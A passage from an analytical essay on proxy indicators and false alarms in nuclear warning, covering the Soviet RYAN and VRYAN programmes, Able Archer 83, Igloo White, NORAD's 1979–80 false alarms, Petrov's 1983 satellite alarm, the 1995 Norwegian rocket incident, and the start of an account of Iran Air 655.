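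The base rate would remain uncertain even with full access. The same 37 years contain about 13,500 days without a nuclear attack on the United States. If each day counts as an independent trial, that record rules out a base rate above roughly 1 in 4,500 per day, again with 95% confidence, but it is consistent with both 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. The illustrative sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives false alarms on 0.1% of quiet days, so the probability of an attack after a single alarm could be anywhere from almost zero to about 18%.

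The false-alarm rate in a crisis is the least well-known number in the calculation above, and it accounted for the difference between 2% and 50%. Measuring it would take records from many crises between nuclear powers, but Hellman's best estimate was based on one crisis.

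## What the archives show about warning by indicators

RYAN, named from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack", was a Soviet programme of warning indicators that ran for most of the 1980s. East German and Soviet records and a declassified American inquiry now show how this large indicator system worked, who distorted it, and how it performed during an exercise that looked like preparation for war.

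Soviet intelligence officers abroad looked for signs that the West was preparing to attack. A separate effort with almost the same name used a computer model in Moscow to compare Soviet and American power. The fullest account of the model is in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which used the name VRYAN for both efforts. Calling the collection effort RYAN and the model VRYAN avoids confusion.

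### The list of indicators

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then chairman of the KGB, told senior officers that their main objective was not to miss the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. The National Security Archive (2018) published the text of his speech from the KGB archive in Ukraine. According to the advisory board, Andropov set up a special institute to work out what officers should collect. He gave it until November, although its staff asked for more time. Some field officers thought the haste had led to badly conceived requirements.

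In February 1983 Moscow sent its London office a telegram with seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Officers were to find out where government leaders would shelter in a war and how much blood the blood banks held. They were also to watch the people who would make a nuclear decision, the places where NATO kept nuclear weapons, and the heads of churches and banks. In the telegram, Moscow assumed that seven to ten days would pass between NATO's preliminary decision to attack and the attack itself. The method depended on that interval, when the signs would appear.

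Officers had to report every two weeks even if they had nothing new. The board notes that the KGB had never before required such negative reports. The rule was sensible in principle, since a service that hears only about alarming signs can't tell how often they appear in quiet times. But London often didn't send its reports, and Moscow had to keep reminding it.

The list of RYAN indicators kept growing. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, comments on records from the Stasi, the East German security ministry that worked with the KGB on RYAN. In October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told the Stasi that a KGB institute had filled seven binders with possible indicators. The 1984 catalogue had 292, divided among politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy.

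Many of the indicators were better than the crowded car parks and lit windows that RYAN is known for. The KGB catalogue also included the removal of nuclear weapons from storage, missile submarines leaving port in a hurry, and bombers flying combat patrols with nuclear weapons. Jones, who works on nuclear history at the National Security Archive, thinks the full catalogue makes the programme look more rational than the shorter list historians had before.

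In the mid-1980s the Stasi reported that it could cover 226 of the 292 indicators, or 77%, "to varying degree". This figure measures performance in CNA's sense, and is weak evidence of whether the system would have given warning in time. A service could reach 77% by covering everything that was easy to see and leaving out whatever was closest to the decision. Some evidence suggests that this happened. Fischer, a retired CIA officer, quotes a 1986 Stasi report acknowledging that the service had not yet found a way to get advance warning of an American decision to launch. He concludes that the KGB and the Stasi counted visible things because they had no agents with access to American plans.

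Fischer also criticises the choice of indicators. Some were based on the assumption that the West would prepare for war as the Warsaw Pact would, by stockpiling oil and slaughtering cattle. Such preparations suit a war that takes weeks to mobilise for, like the German invasion of 1941. He found no sign that the two services had ranked or weighted the indicators, or decided how many had to appear before they concluded that an attack was coming.

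An unweighted count of indicators is hard to interpret because one event can trigger several of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 226 indicators has a 5% chance of appearing in an ordinary month. About 11 will then appear each month even when no attack is being prepared. If they appear independently, the monthly count will nearly always be between 5 and 20, and a count of 30 would seem to be overwhelming evidence that something unusual was happening. But indicators on a list like this are not independent. One long emergency meeting at the White House could fill the car park, keep the lights on, and make officials cancel speeches and leave receptions. Each of those is a separate entry in the KGB's catalogue, so two or three ordinary events could produce a count of 30.

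### The computer model and its score

The KGB developed VRYAN in the mid-1970s, but *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*, in The National Interest, dates the program to 1979. The advisory board describes a database of about 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly drawn from the military, political and economic factors that Soviet analysts believed had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force and natural resources.

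The program set the combined power of the United States at 100 and expressed Soviet power on the same scale.

| Soviet score | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable safety margin |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The score reported for 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the KGB and the military would tell political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security |

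Some KGB officers at first expected the score to improve as Soviet technology advanced, but by 1984 it had fallen to 45. The board's description of the model gives no score for any other year, so there is no way to tell how fast the score fell or when it dropped below 60.

A score of 45 was far below the level the model's specialists considered safe, and only five points above the critical threshold. The KGB reportedly sent the results every month to the Politburo, the small group that ran the Soviet Union, but the board could not establish how much the scores influenced Politburo members. It found no apparent link between the model and military operational plans, and no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the scores. One partly censored passage mentions a pre-emptive Soviet attack within weeks of a score below 40, but the censorship hides the source of that claim.

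The board suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers and the model put a number on a confusing situation. The number may have been roughly right, since the Soviet economy was falling behind. The KGB's mistake was to use relative power as a proxy for the danger of attack, on the assumption that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. Yet until 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it did not attack the Soviet Union. At most, a falling score was a reason to raise the base rate a little, not evidence that anyone in Washington was preparing a strike.

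The wartime origin of the weights was another weakness. Labour reserves and raw materials matter a great deal in a four-year war, but much less in an hour-long missile exchange. This is a case of distribution shift, because the KGB took its weights from one type of war and used them to judge the risk of another.

VRYAN's misleading score looks like an ordinary proxy error under the three-way test. The board describes no broken part that caused the score to fall, and no one who gained by lowering it. The classification would change if the designers had adjusted the weights until the model "predicted" the German attack of 1941, because they would then have selected on the proxy. The board had not seen the model's individual elements, so its account can't settle which kind of error this was.

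### What London reported, and why

Much of what is known about the collection effort comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a senior KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence. He called RYAN "a vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment". Moscow required its officers to report alarming signs, and they did so even when they doubted the signs. The reports then alarmed Moscow, which asked for more.

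The advisory board, whose sources included Gordievsky, gives several examples from March 1984. The head of the London office told an officer to report a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in southern England. The story came from a British newspaper, but the office sent it to Moscow as a top-priority cable marked as strategically important, a format it had not used for more than three years. The same month, a junior officer heard a BBC report about cruise missiles and sent a second urgent message.

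The London office also reported a local campaign for blood donors, because its instructions asked for evidence of blood drives. Headquarters praised the office's work that month and singled out this report as especially interesting. None of the London officers who did political reporting on RYAN believed that an attack was imminent. Two of them had complained to their chief that headquarters was wrong, and they thought their own office was partly to blame because it had sent alarmist reports to satisfy the demand.

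Reporting practice made the problem worse because KGB offices did not usually name specific sources, so Moscow could not easily see that an item came from a newspaper. Two officers who reported the same story from the British press might therefore look like independent sources. Officers also forwarded almost any sign they could find, so the likelihood ratio of a report must have fallen towards 1.

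This is a Goodhart-style failure. Officers chose what to send according to what headquarters rewarded, and without that demand a blood donor campaign would hardly have become secret intelligence. The selection misled Moscow without anyone having to lie, because it removed the ordinary explanations and left only the signs that fitted the list. The campaign was real, and the missile exercise presumably was too.

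It is less certain how much harm this did. The best-dated examples come from four months after the supposed peak of the crisis, so they can't explain what Soviet leaders believed in November 1983. The cycle also didn't keep growing, and by the summer of 1984 the urgency had faded. In January 1985, a senior friend in Moscow answered with "a strong Russian expletive" when the acting head of the London office brought up RYAN.

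RYAN continued after people had stopped worrying about an attack. Fischer disputes Gordievsky's account that it began to wind down in 1984, because Stasi records show that the KGB expanded its staff that summer. Both could be right, because an organisation can grow while its staff lose interest. The Stasi started systematic collection only in 1985, and the KGB was still producing monthly summaries in April 1989. Vadim Bakatin, the KGB's last chairman, described RYAN as regular reports that a given country was not about to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union.

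### The doubts of August 1984

Some of those in charge of RYAN could see its weaknesses. In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, spent several days in Berlin discussing RYAN with the Stasi. Markus Wolf, head of East German foreign intelligence, sent a colleague a summary of the talks, *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984).

Shapkin warned that the large number of Western measures, and the indicators that pointed to them, could be deceptive. He also noted that about a third of Western nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a decision to attack would not necessarily set off all the indicators on the list. Because NATO could launch those forces without first moving supplies or cancelling leave, a surprise attack might produce fewer signs than a large exercise.

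To fix this, he tried to keep only the indicators that an attacker could not do without. A sign that must appear before every attack is valuable even if it often appears at other times, because its absence is reassuring. If attackers can skip a sign, its absence is not reassuring, and seeing it is not very alarming if it is common in peacetime. Shapkin preferred to obtain the West's plans and decisions, and saw the list as a fallback for when agents could not get them.

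According to the note, the KGB planned to withhold the catalogue from officers in the field and give each of them an assignment derived from it, both for secrecy and to avoid stock phrases in the reports. This would also have reduced the incentive to write reports to fit the list. An officer who didn't know the exact indicators couldn't supply them as easily, though he could still guess what headquarters wanted to hear.

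Shapkin had doubts about computers too. He told the Stasi that, in Soviet experience, computer projects might never be put into practice unless their designers had solved the problems of logic, software and compatibility. Jones credits this remark to Wolf and presents it as East German scepticism about Soviet computing, but in Wolf's note the advice comes from Shapkin. Jones also infers that both men feared a false warning could lead to a pre-emptive Soviet strike. That inference is reasonable, but neither man says so in the note.

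The KGB responded to these problems mainly by adding staff. It earmarked 300 posts for RYAN, 50 of them for a new division that would monitor the indicators around the clock. The extra staff could process more reports, but they could not make an indicator such as a crowded car park better evidence of an attack.

### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, six weeks after September's false satellite alarm, NATO held a command exercise called Able Archer 83. It rehearsed the change from conventional to nuclear war and ended Autumn Forge, a months-long series of manoeuvres. NATO held the exercise every year, and Soviet intelligence always watched it. The 1983 version used new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and for the first time its messages simulated NATO forces moving through every stage from normal readiness to general alert.

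Much of what NATO did that autumn matched indicators in the KGB catalogue. Jones points out several of the matches in the table below.

| Indicator in the catalogue | What happened in autumn 1983 |
|---|---|
| Mass flights of troops from the United States to Europe in C-5A and C-141 transports | The United States flew at least 16,000 troops to Europe, in radio silence, during the wider manoeuvres |
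| Issue of protective gear against weapons of mass destruction | Participants put on protective equipment in response to simulated chemical attacks |
| Staffs move to reserve command centres | Participants moved to an alternate war headquarters |
| Significant changes in military communications | NATO used a new message format for releasing nuclear weapons |
| NATO declares a higher state of alert | Exercise messages simulated each stage up to a general alert |

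The comparison uses a version of the catalogue from 1984, and nobody can be sure which entries existed in November 1983. The exercise may even have prompted some of them. But officers certainly had the telegram of February 1983, which told them to expect NATO to prepare an attack under the guise of manoeuvres or training.

That instruction made an exercise very hard to dismiss. Able Archer rehearsed what NATO would do before using nuclear weapons, so almost everything an observer could see would look the same in a rehearsal and in an attack disguised as one. An analyst could use the indicators to distinguish either from a quiet week, but hardly from each other, because the likelihood ratio between the two was close to 1. The analyst therefore had to rely on base rates. NATO had held the exercise every year and had never used it to start a war.

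The catalogue did not settle how to interpret exercises. One entry covers unusual activity by NATO staffs only if it is not part of a large command exercise, a condition that would have excluded much of Able Archer. Another covers troops whom NATO keeps at increased readiness "under the pretext to conduct exercises". Extensive exercises by American strategic forces are an indicator, and so is the cancellation of scheduled exercises at missile training and test sites. There may be a good military reason for each entry, but together they let an anxious analyst treat either an exercise or its cancellation as a warning.

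If the exercise did mislead Soviet intelligence, that was an ordinary proxy error. NATO's staff were practising procedures and had no plan to fool RYAN, and the exercise would have resembled an attack whether or not Moscow rewarded alarming reports. The reporting cycle may have made Moscow readier to believe the signs, but the surviving evidence suggests that the false alarm itself went from headquarters to the field. According to Gordievsky, Moscow sent its offices in Western Europe a telegram on 8 or 9 November reporting a non-existent alert at American bases.

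### How close 1983 came to war

The advisory board reviewed hundreds of documents and held more than 75 interviews. It concluded that Soviet leaders genuinely feared an American first strike, perhaps under cover of an exercise, and that American intelligence had been wrong to dismiss the fear as propaganda. It also urged analysts to set out alternative scenarios. The board called the Soviet military reaction to Able Archer unparalleled in scale. Soviet forces moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them. They also grounded aircraft from 4 to 10 November, except for intelligence flights, probably to have as many as possible ready for combat.

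Soviet sources published since then support part of this. A February 1984 article in a confidential journal of the Soviet General Staff, cited by the National Security Archive, described how hard it had been to tell NATO's 1983 exercises from preparations for large-scale aggression. This is better evidence of real concern than the defence minister's similar warning in *Pravda* the previous November, because the journal was not written for the public. Viktor Yesin, a retired missile forces general, recalled in an interview that his and other nuclear forces went on combat alert, although he never came close to launching. The Archive accepts that there is no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch.

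The historian Simon Miles argues in "The War Scare that Wasn't" that the danger has been exaggerated. One of his arguments, as summarised in the Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?*, is that the alert in East Germany and Poland began and ended before the exercise did. If so, Able Archer can't have kept the forces on alert, although they might have been preparing for it. The board's dates conflict with this, since the grounding overlapped with the exercise by four days and the alert seems to have ended only by 11 November. Censors removed much of the relevant passage from the board's report, so readers can't check the basis for its dates.

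Others who doubt the danger point to what Soviet leaders said in private. In May 1983 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the Politburo that he did not think the Americans would dare to use nuclear missiles without sufficient reason, and that their allies would hold them back. Andropov told the head of the Stasi in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war", and added that he might be wrong. Fischer takes this as a sign that Soviet leaders were less frightened than they seemed, while the National Security Archive calls it ominous.

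*The 1983 War Scare* (Jones, 2013) contrasts two former CIA officials who also disagree. Fritz Ermarth, who wrote the agency's first analysis of the episode, argued that the CIA knew Soviet military procedures well enough to recognise real preparations, and that these were not real. Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, later concluded that Soviet leaders might not have expected an attack that November but did believe the situation was very dangerous.

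Ermarth's argument has the same weakness as RYAN, because both rely on a list of expected preparations to infer intentions. American intelligence normally expected a large-scale mobilisation before a Soviet attack on NATO, and saw none in November 1983. But the board questioned whether American intelligence would have detected the preparations. A limited alert would also make sense for a government that feared attack but did not want to provoke one.

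The evidence has serious gaps. Historians have complained of an "echo chamber" in which writers repeat the same few sources, and for years most of the detail about RYAN came from Gordievsky. British officials debriefed him about 150 times and found no significant inaccuracies, and a Czechoslovak intelligence officer partly confirmed his account. KGB annual reports and Andropov's speeches have since shown that the programme existed and had high priority. But Gordievsky and his co-author reproduced only the first page of the February 1983 telegram in facsimile and gave the rest only in English translation.

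The most important missing document is a RYAN report from November 1983. Schaefer and colleagues did not have one, and the monthly summaries available to them start in August 1986. The later reports are fairly calm, and the one on Able Archer 87 correctly described the move to a war footing as simulated. An equally careful report from 1983 would weaken the case that the indicators had misled Moscow.

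The Stasi (1983) notes date from 4 October 1983 and concern earlier talks with Kryuchkov, who told the East Germans that the KGB was still working on the problem and had taken no central decisions. Jones found the document's date of 7 November, the day Able Archer began, suggestive, but that is the date of the covering letter. The notes are therefore not evidence of alarm during the exercise. If anything, they suggest that RYAN was still unfinished a month before.

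Soviet recollections are also hard to use because Soviet officers knew the manoeuvres as Autumn Forge. Several senior figures later had no memory of Able Archer, but this did not show that little had happened. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a later head of the General Staff, did not remember Able Archer either, but he recalled Autumn Forge and Reforger, the troop airlift within it, as the most dangerous exercises.

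The records show clearly that RYAN existed and that Moscow was anxious, but they are much weaker evidence that a misleading indicator led to a military alert. Soviet forces had their own intelligence and could have reacted to the exercise without the KGB's list. The case is therefore good evidence that rewarding people for reporting indicators can corrupt the reports, but it does not show that corrupted reports nearly caused a war.

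### Igloo White

An opponent can also distort indicators. In the late 1960s and early 1970s the US Air Force ran Igloo White, an operation against the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads through Laos that supplied North Vietnamese forces in the south. Igloo White was designed to find targets rather than warn of war, but it relied on proxies in much the same way. Aircraft dropped sensors along the roads to detect sound or ground vibrations. Other aircraft relayed the signals to a centre in Thailand, where analysts used computers to estimate a convoy's position and direction. The centre passed the position on for an air strike.

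The sensors registered noise and vibration, which trucks produce but other things can too. The historian Paul Edwards recounts in *The Closed World* (1996) that the North Vietnamese and their allies learned to exploit this. They reportedly played recordings of truck engines and put out bags of urine to confuse the sensors, so that American aircraft bombed empty jungle. This would be a clear case of adversarial Goodhart failure, because the opponent chose its actions to trigger the proxy. The use of decoys is much easier to establish than the number of strikes they drew.

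The Air Force judged its success largely by the number of trucks it destroyed, and that count was also a proxy. The aim was to reduce the supplies reaching the south, but nobody could observe those directly. Crews often attacked at night and had to judge the result from what they could see from the air, such as an explosion or a fire. Edwards cites an official claim of about 35,000 trucks destroyed. In 1971 a US Senate subcommittee reported that the previous year's claimed kills greatly exceeded the number of trucks the American embassy believed to be in all of North Vietnam. Reconnaissance aircraft rarely found the wrecks in daylight.

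The doubtful truck count is harder to classify than the decoys. A crew that mistook a fire for a burning truck made an ordinary proxy error, and crews might count a repaired truck twice by accident. The count was a Goodhart-style failure to the extent that crews and commanders recorded doubtful cases as kills because their superiors judged them by the total. The large discrepancy the Senate subcommittee described shows that the count was unreliable, but not how much of the excess came from honest mistakes and how much from pressure to report success.

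## What official inquiries found about false alarms and mistaken shoot-downs

Historians cannot trace any Soviet decision to a particular RYAN report. False alarms and mistaken shoot-downs are easier to study, because investigators could often compare what a machine recorded with what its operators saw and did. Between 1979 and 1995, American, Soviet and Russian officers disbelieved several alarms of a missile attack or waited for them to pass. American air defence crews believed mistaken readings and shot down an airliner in 1988 and two friendly warplanes in 2003.

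### NORAD's false attacks of 1979 and 1980

False indications were common at NORAD. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences about possible threats over 18 months, or about one every four days. Routine conferences were becoming more frequent, with more in the first half of 1980 than in all of 1979. Each followed either a physical event that a sensor had detected or a change to the sensors. Computers and communications equipment also produced false data with no outside cause. NORAD spokesmen thought this might happen two or three times a year, but they were guessing, because NORAD had kept no records of it before June 1980.

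The alarm of 9 November 1979 came from a simulated Soviet attack, not a sensor. The simulation, meant for testing NORAD's computers, got into the live warning display at the command's headquarters in Colorado, and the system automatically sent it to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained this to President Carter in a memorandum, which Odom (1979) passed to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, in *NORAD False Alarm*. Because the simulation was designed to look like an attack, NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was not real and began the procedures for a mass raid.

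Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon received some of the sensor data directly, without NORAD's processing. Within a minute they noticed that it did not match NORAD's display, which showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way. The radars were working normally and had detected no missiles, and the infrared satellites had detected no launches. According to Brown, a threat assessment conference judged the attack spurious in less than six minutes. In the National Security Archive's more alarming account, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway" eight minutes after its screens showed 1,400 missiles approaching. Brown was reassuring the president about his own department's system, so his timing is not necessarily more reliable.

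NORAD launched ten fighters during the alarm. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts that the president's airborne command post also took off, without the president. Brown acknowledged mistakes and ordered a review of the procedures for launching these aircraft. No nuclear-armed aircraft had moved.

Press reports blamed a NORAD employee for loading the wrong tape. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused the failure, which his investigators could not reproduce in four months of tests. Human error and a computer fault both count as system faults under the three-way test, because no real signal had misled anyone.

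The false alarms of June 1980 began with a message that NORAD sent continuously to check its lines to the other command posts. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip in the communications equipment began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own display received its data by another route and showed no attack, and NORAD could not see what it was sending to the other command posts.

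Brown's next memorandum to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), describes the sequence of false alarms. On 28 May a display at Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody acted on it. Early on 3 June the display showed 2 missiles and then 200. Within two minutes the command had ordered its bomber crews to start their engines, and a few minutes later the display showed 2,020 missiles. Twelve minutes into the alarm, the Pentagon's display began to show 200 missiles, and then 220 land-based missiles, all of which had supposedly landed already.

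Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow any pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. Only the lack of sensor detections also showed that the November alarm was false, because the false data in that case came from a carefully designed scenario.

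The duty officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference on 3 June to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But Pacific Command prepared its airborne command post for take-off when such a conference met, and that night the aircraft took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack. Pacific Command was in effect using the conference as a proxy for danger, and in this case the proxy was misleading.

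NORAD installed a program to catch a repeat of the 3 June error, but it failed to stop false data on 6 June, when engineers were running the system in its 3 June configuration to find the fault. Strategic Air Command's bomber crews started their engines again. Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip, although NORAD could not make it fail again in tests. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, also blamed weak checks on outgoing messages. NORAD replaced the line check with an ordinary test message and built a separate $16 million test centre to keep simulated attacks off the live system. Under the three-way test, the June 1980 alarms count as another fault in the system.

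One well-known story about these alarms is hard to date. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom rang a third time and told him that other warning systems showed nothing. The Archive's 2012 account places the calls in November 1979. They would fit 3 June 1980 at least as well, since that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. and the faulty chip was producing 2s. On either date, the story is hard to reconcile with the official picture of a quickly contained error. Brown wrote that duty officers in the 1980 incidents knew from the start that the alarm was probably false. If Gates is right, Brzezinski did not know this when he was about to call the president.

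In October 1979 and March 1980, the alarms came from the sensors themselves, so nobody could dismiss them by finding that the sensors had detected nothing. Odom took a call at four in the morning on 3 October about a submarine missile off Oregon. He told Brzezinski that it had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The missiles of March 1980 were real, and Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) reported that one's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Comparing the display with the sensors is a good way to catch faulty equipment, but it is much less useful for catching a proxy error, which requires either a different kind of sensor or enough time to see where the object goes.

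Officials judged the danger of the June alarms differently. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been close to starting a nuclear war. Charles Bowsher, who headed the GAO, told Congress that American forces "came uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Bowsher (1985), in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, added that false events had not stopped. Hart and Goldwater's judgement is compatible with Bowsher's, because crews can react too soon without coming close to launching a nuclear attack. In a more serious objection, summarised by the Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that if the same alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis, officers might have launched the bombers or done something worse. A missile test at the same time would have removed the main reason for doubting the alarm, because the sensors would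 have detected a launch.

Brown also worried that repeated false alarms might cause officers to ignore a real one. Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, complained of complacency about false alerts that were "not a rare occurrence". *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) has brought the June alarms into the debate about artificial intelligence in nuclear command, pointing out that people normally can't tell how an AI system reached its assessment. In 1980, duty officers could compare the computer's output with the sensor indications on the same boards. They couldn't have done this if software had combined everything into a single conclusion.

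### Sunlight over Montana

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow where staff checked warnings from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The system reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. Ground radars gave Soviet leaders perhaps 15 minutes to respond to an attack. The satellites, which had joined the command system that year, were supposed to extend this to about 30.

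The satellites detected the infrared glow of rocket exhaust. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) explain in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that designers had tried to avoid false alarms from reflected sunlight by having the satellites view the American missile fields at a very shallow angle. At that angle, a rising missile would soon appear against black space. Sunlight reflected from clouds near the ground would have to cross a long stretch of atmosphere, which absorbs infrared light at the wavelengths the satellites probably used. The drawback was that the satellites could not detect a missile until it had climbed at least 10 kilometres, about a minute into its flight.

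On that night the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana were in line, which can happen only near an equinox. Forden and colleagues think that high clouds above the base reflected sunlight like mirrors, sending far more of it to the satellite than clouds normally would. The clouds were also above much of the air that should have absorbed the light. They call this explanation speculation, but the Soviet Union's response is consistent with it. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently dedicated a satellite in a different orbit to watching the same missile fields from another angle, so that sunlight would not dazzle both satellites at once.

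The Soviet alarm comes closer to a Goodhart-style failure than either NORAD alarm, though it looks like an ordinary proxy error. Engineers had chosen the viewing angle because it reduced false alarms, but it also made the mirror effect possible. If they had chosen it by comparing false-alarm counts in tests that did not include an equinox, they would have selected on the proxy and fitted the system to unrepresentative conditions. But they had a sound physical reason for the angle, and no published record describes the tests. The Soviet computers also had a program to filter out cloud reflections, which failed, according to RFE/RL. The cause may have been a software fault, or the program may never have encountered reflections that bright.

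Petrov gave several reasons for disbelieving the alarm, and Physics Today lists three of them. He thought the United States would start a nuclear war with a huge salvo, not five missiles, he did not trust the new satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing. The radar evidence was weak at first, because missiles from Montana would not have risen into the radars' view for several more minutes. Until then, the radars would have shown nothing whether or not the attack was real, so the likelihood ratio of this evidence was close to 1.

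His strongest reason was therefore the number of missiles. A report of five launches was unlikely if the United States was attacking and quite likely if the satellites were faulty. However, this reasoning depended on his being right about American plans. An attacker could fire a few missiles first to disable radars or command posts, and twelve years later a single rocket worried Russian officers for that reason. The number of missiles also would not have helped anyone recognize NORAD's November 1979 alarm as false, because that alarm showed more than a thousand.

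Chatham House, a British research institute, suggests that Petrov may have reached his conclusion by intuition, without knowing how ambiguous the data were. If so, he may have partly reconstructed the reasons he gave interviewers years later. Accounts also differ over what he did. Forden and colleagues write that he took no action, while in other versions he telephoned his superiors and reported a false alarm. Petrov recalled General Staff officers ringing him for more information, so the system may have forwarded the warnings to them automatically. *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), published by the Russian research organisation PIR Center, is sceptical of the story, which has been popular in the Western media since 1993.

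Whether the alarm could have led to war depends on what Petrov's superiors would have done. Physics Today assumes that the Soviet Union would almost certainly have retaliated against an attack, but that does not show how it would have responded to an alarm from one satellite system. Pavel Podvig dates Soviet plans for a warning system that could support launch on warning to about 1972, but Soviet forces still relied mainly on absorbing a first strike and retaliating with whatever survived. That strategy gave Soviet leaders less reason to act on an unconfirmed report. Petrov avoided one mistake, but nobody knows how many other people would also have had to make one for war to start.

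Petrov's superiors first praised him and later reprimanded him over his paperwork. He believed investigators wanted to blame him because admitting that the equipment had gone into service too early would have embarrassed its designers. If he was right, other Soviet officers had a reason to report the next alarm without questioning it.

### The Norwegian research rocket of 1995

Early on 25 January 1995, American and Norwegian scientists launched a rocket from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radars measured its height and speed, and both looked like those of a Trident, the missile carried by American submarines. The island was a regular launch site, but this rocket, a four-stage Black Brant XII, had a different configuration from the ones scientists usually launched there.

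Forden and colleagues show how closely the rocket's flight resembled a Trident missile's. The first two stages fell away too low for the radars to detect. The third burned out below the radars' horizon but coasted up into view, where it trailed the rocket at about the distance and speed of a Trident's discarded first stage. The fourth stage then flew like a Trident powered by its second stage, and the rocket dropped its nosecone at about the same height as a Trident would. Forden and colleagues consider it nearly certain that the radar computers were programmed to raise an alarm when they detected this combination.

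The best evidence that the rocket was harmless was that it was flying away from Russia. But an anxious analyst could explain this away, because the rocket crossed the path that land-based missiles would take from the United States to Moscow. A Trident missile on that course could have exploded its warheads high in the atmosphere to blind the radars before a larger attack.

The evidence against an attack probably came from satellites. Russia had a full set of them watching the American missile fields, and they would have shown that no land-based missiles were in flight. A blinding attack makes little sense if no other missiles follow it. But Russia could not watch the oceans properly, so its officers could not rule out missiles from other submarines, which may be why they reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert. Forden and colleagues calculated that a Trident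 attack from the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow less than ten minutes after radar detected it, so in a real attack, waiting for certainty could have used up all the time Russian leaders had to respond.

The alarm was an ordinary proxy error. The radars measured a real rocket correctly, and nobody had optimised the research rocket to look like a Trident. Information may also have been mishandled. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) mentions possible lapses in communication, and Chatham House treats the incident as a lesson in the importance of sharing information. Radar crews who expected a scientific launch from that island that morning would have started with a much lower estimate of the probability of an attack.

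Accounts still differ on how serious the alarm became. The BBC's *'Somebody perhaps decided to test us'* (2026) quotes Peter Pry, a military adviser, who wrote that no leader of a nuclear power had previously opened his nuclear briefcase in earnest under a perceived threat. Russia Matters quotes a former CIA official who called it the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. Podvig gave it "three out of 10" and suggested that someone might have staged the briefcase scene for President Yeltsin the next day. Vladimir Dvorkin, a Russian nuclear expert, said there was no danger at all.

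Yeltsin told the press the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time and had followed the rocket's path with his commanders, according to the Nuclear Museum. This is direct testimony, but he would have said the same if Podvig's suspicion were correct. The museum also quotes James Woolsey, a former CIA director, who described "some sort of alert, not a full strategic alert". Russia has never released official details. There is good evidence that the radars raised an alarm and that it went far up the chain of command, but there is little evidence that anyone seriously considered a launch. This weakens the estimate by Barrett and colleagues, whose model uses the 1995 incident as its only case of leaders considering a launch in calm times.

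Russian experts argued that the January 1995 incident proved their system worked. American officials had concluded the same about NORAD in 1979, when Brzezinski told Carter that, in Brown's view, "the system has been vindicated". A dismissed alarm shows that people can catch an error under the conditions of that day. In 1995 those conditions included friendly relations with Washington and a full set of satellites. By 2000, according to Forden and colleagues, most of the satellites had failed or were drifting, and the system could watch the American missile fields for at most 17 hours a day.

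### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and military aircraft. About seven minutes later the cruiser fired two missiles at the Airbus and killed all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US military's investigation, could check the crew's memories against tapes from Aegis, the ship's radar and combat system.

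The tapes showed an airliner on a normal flight, climbing steadily inside a commercial air corridor. Shortly before the launch, it was at about 12,000 feet, flying at 380 knots. Its transponder, a radio device that replies to identification signals, was sending a civilian code. But some of the ship's crew told the captain, Will Rogers, that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, and one had reported a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

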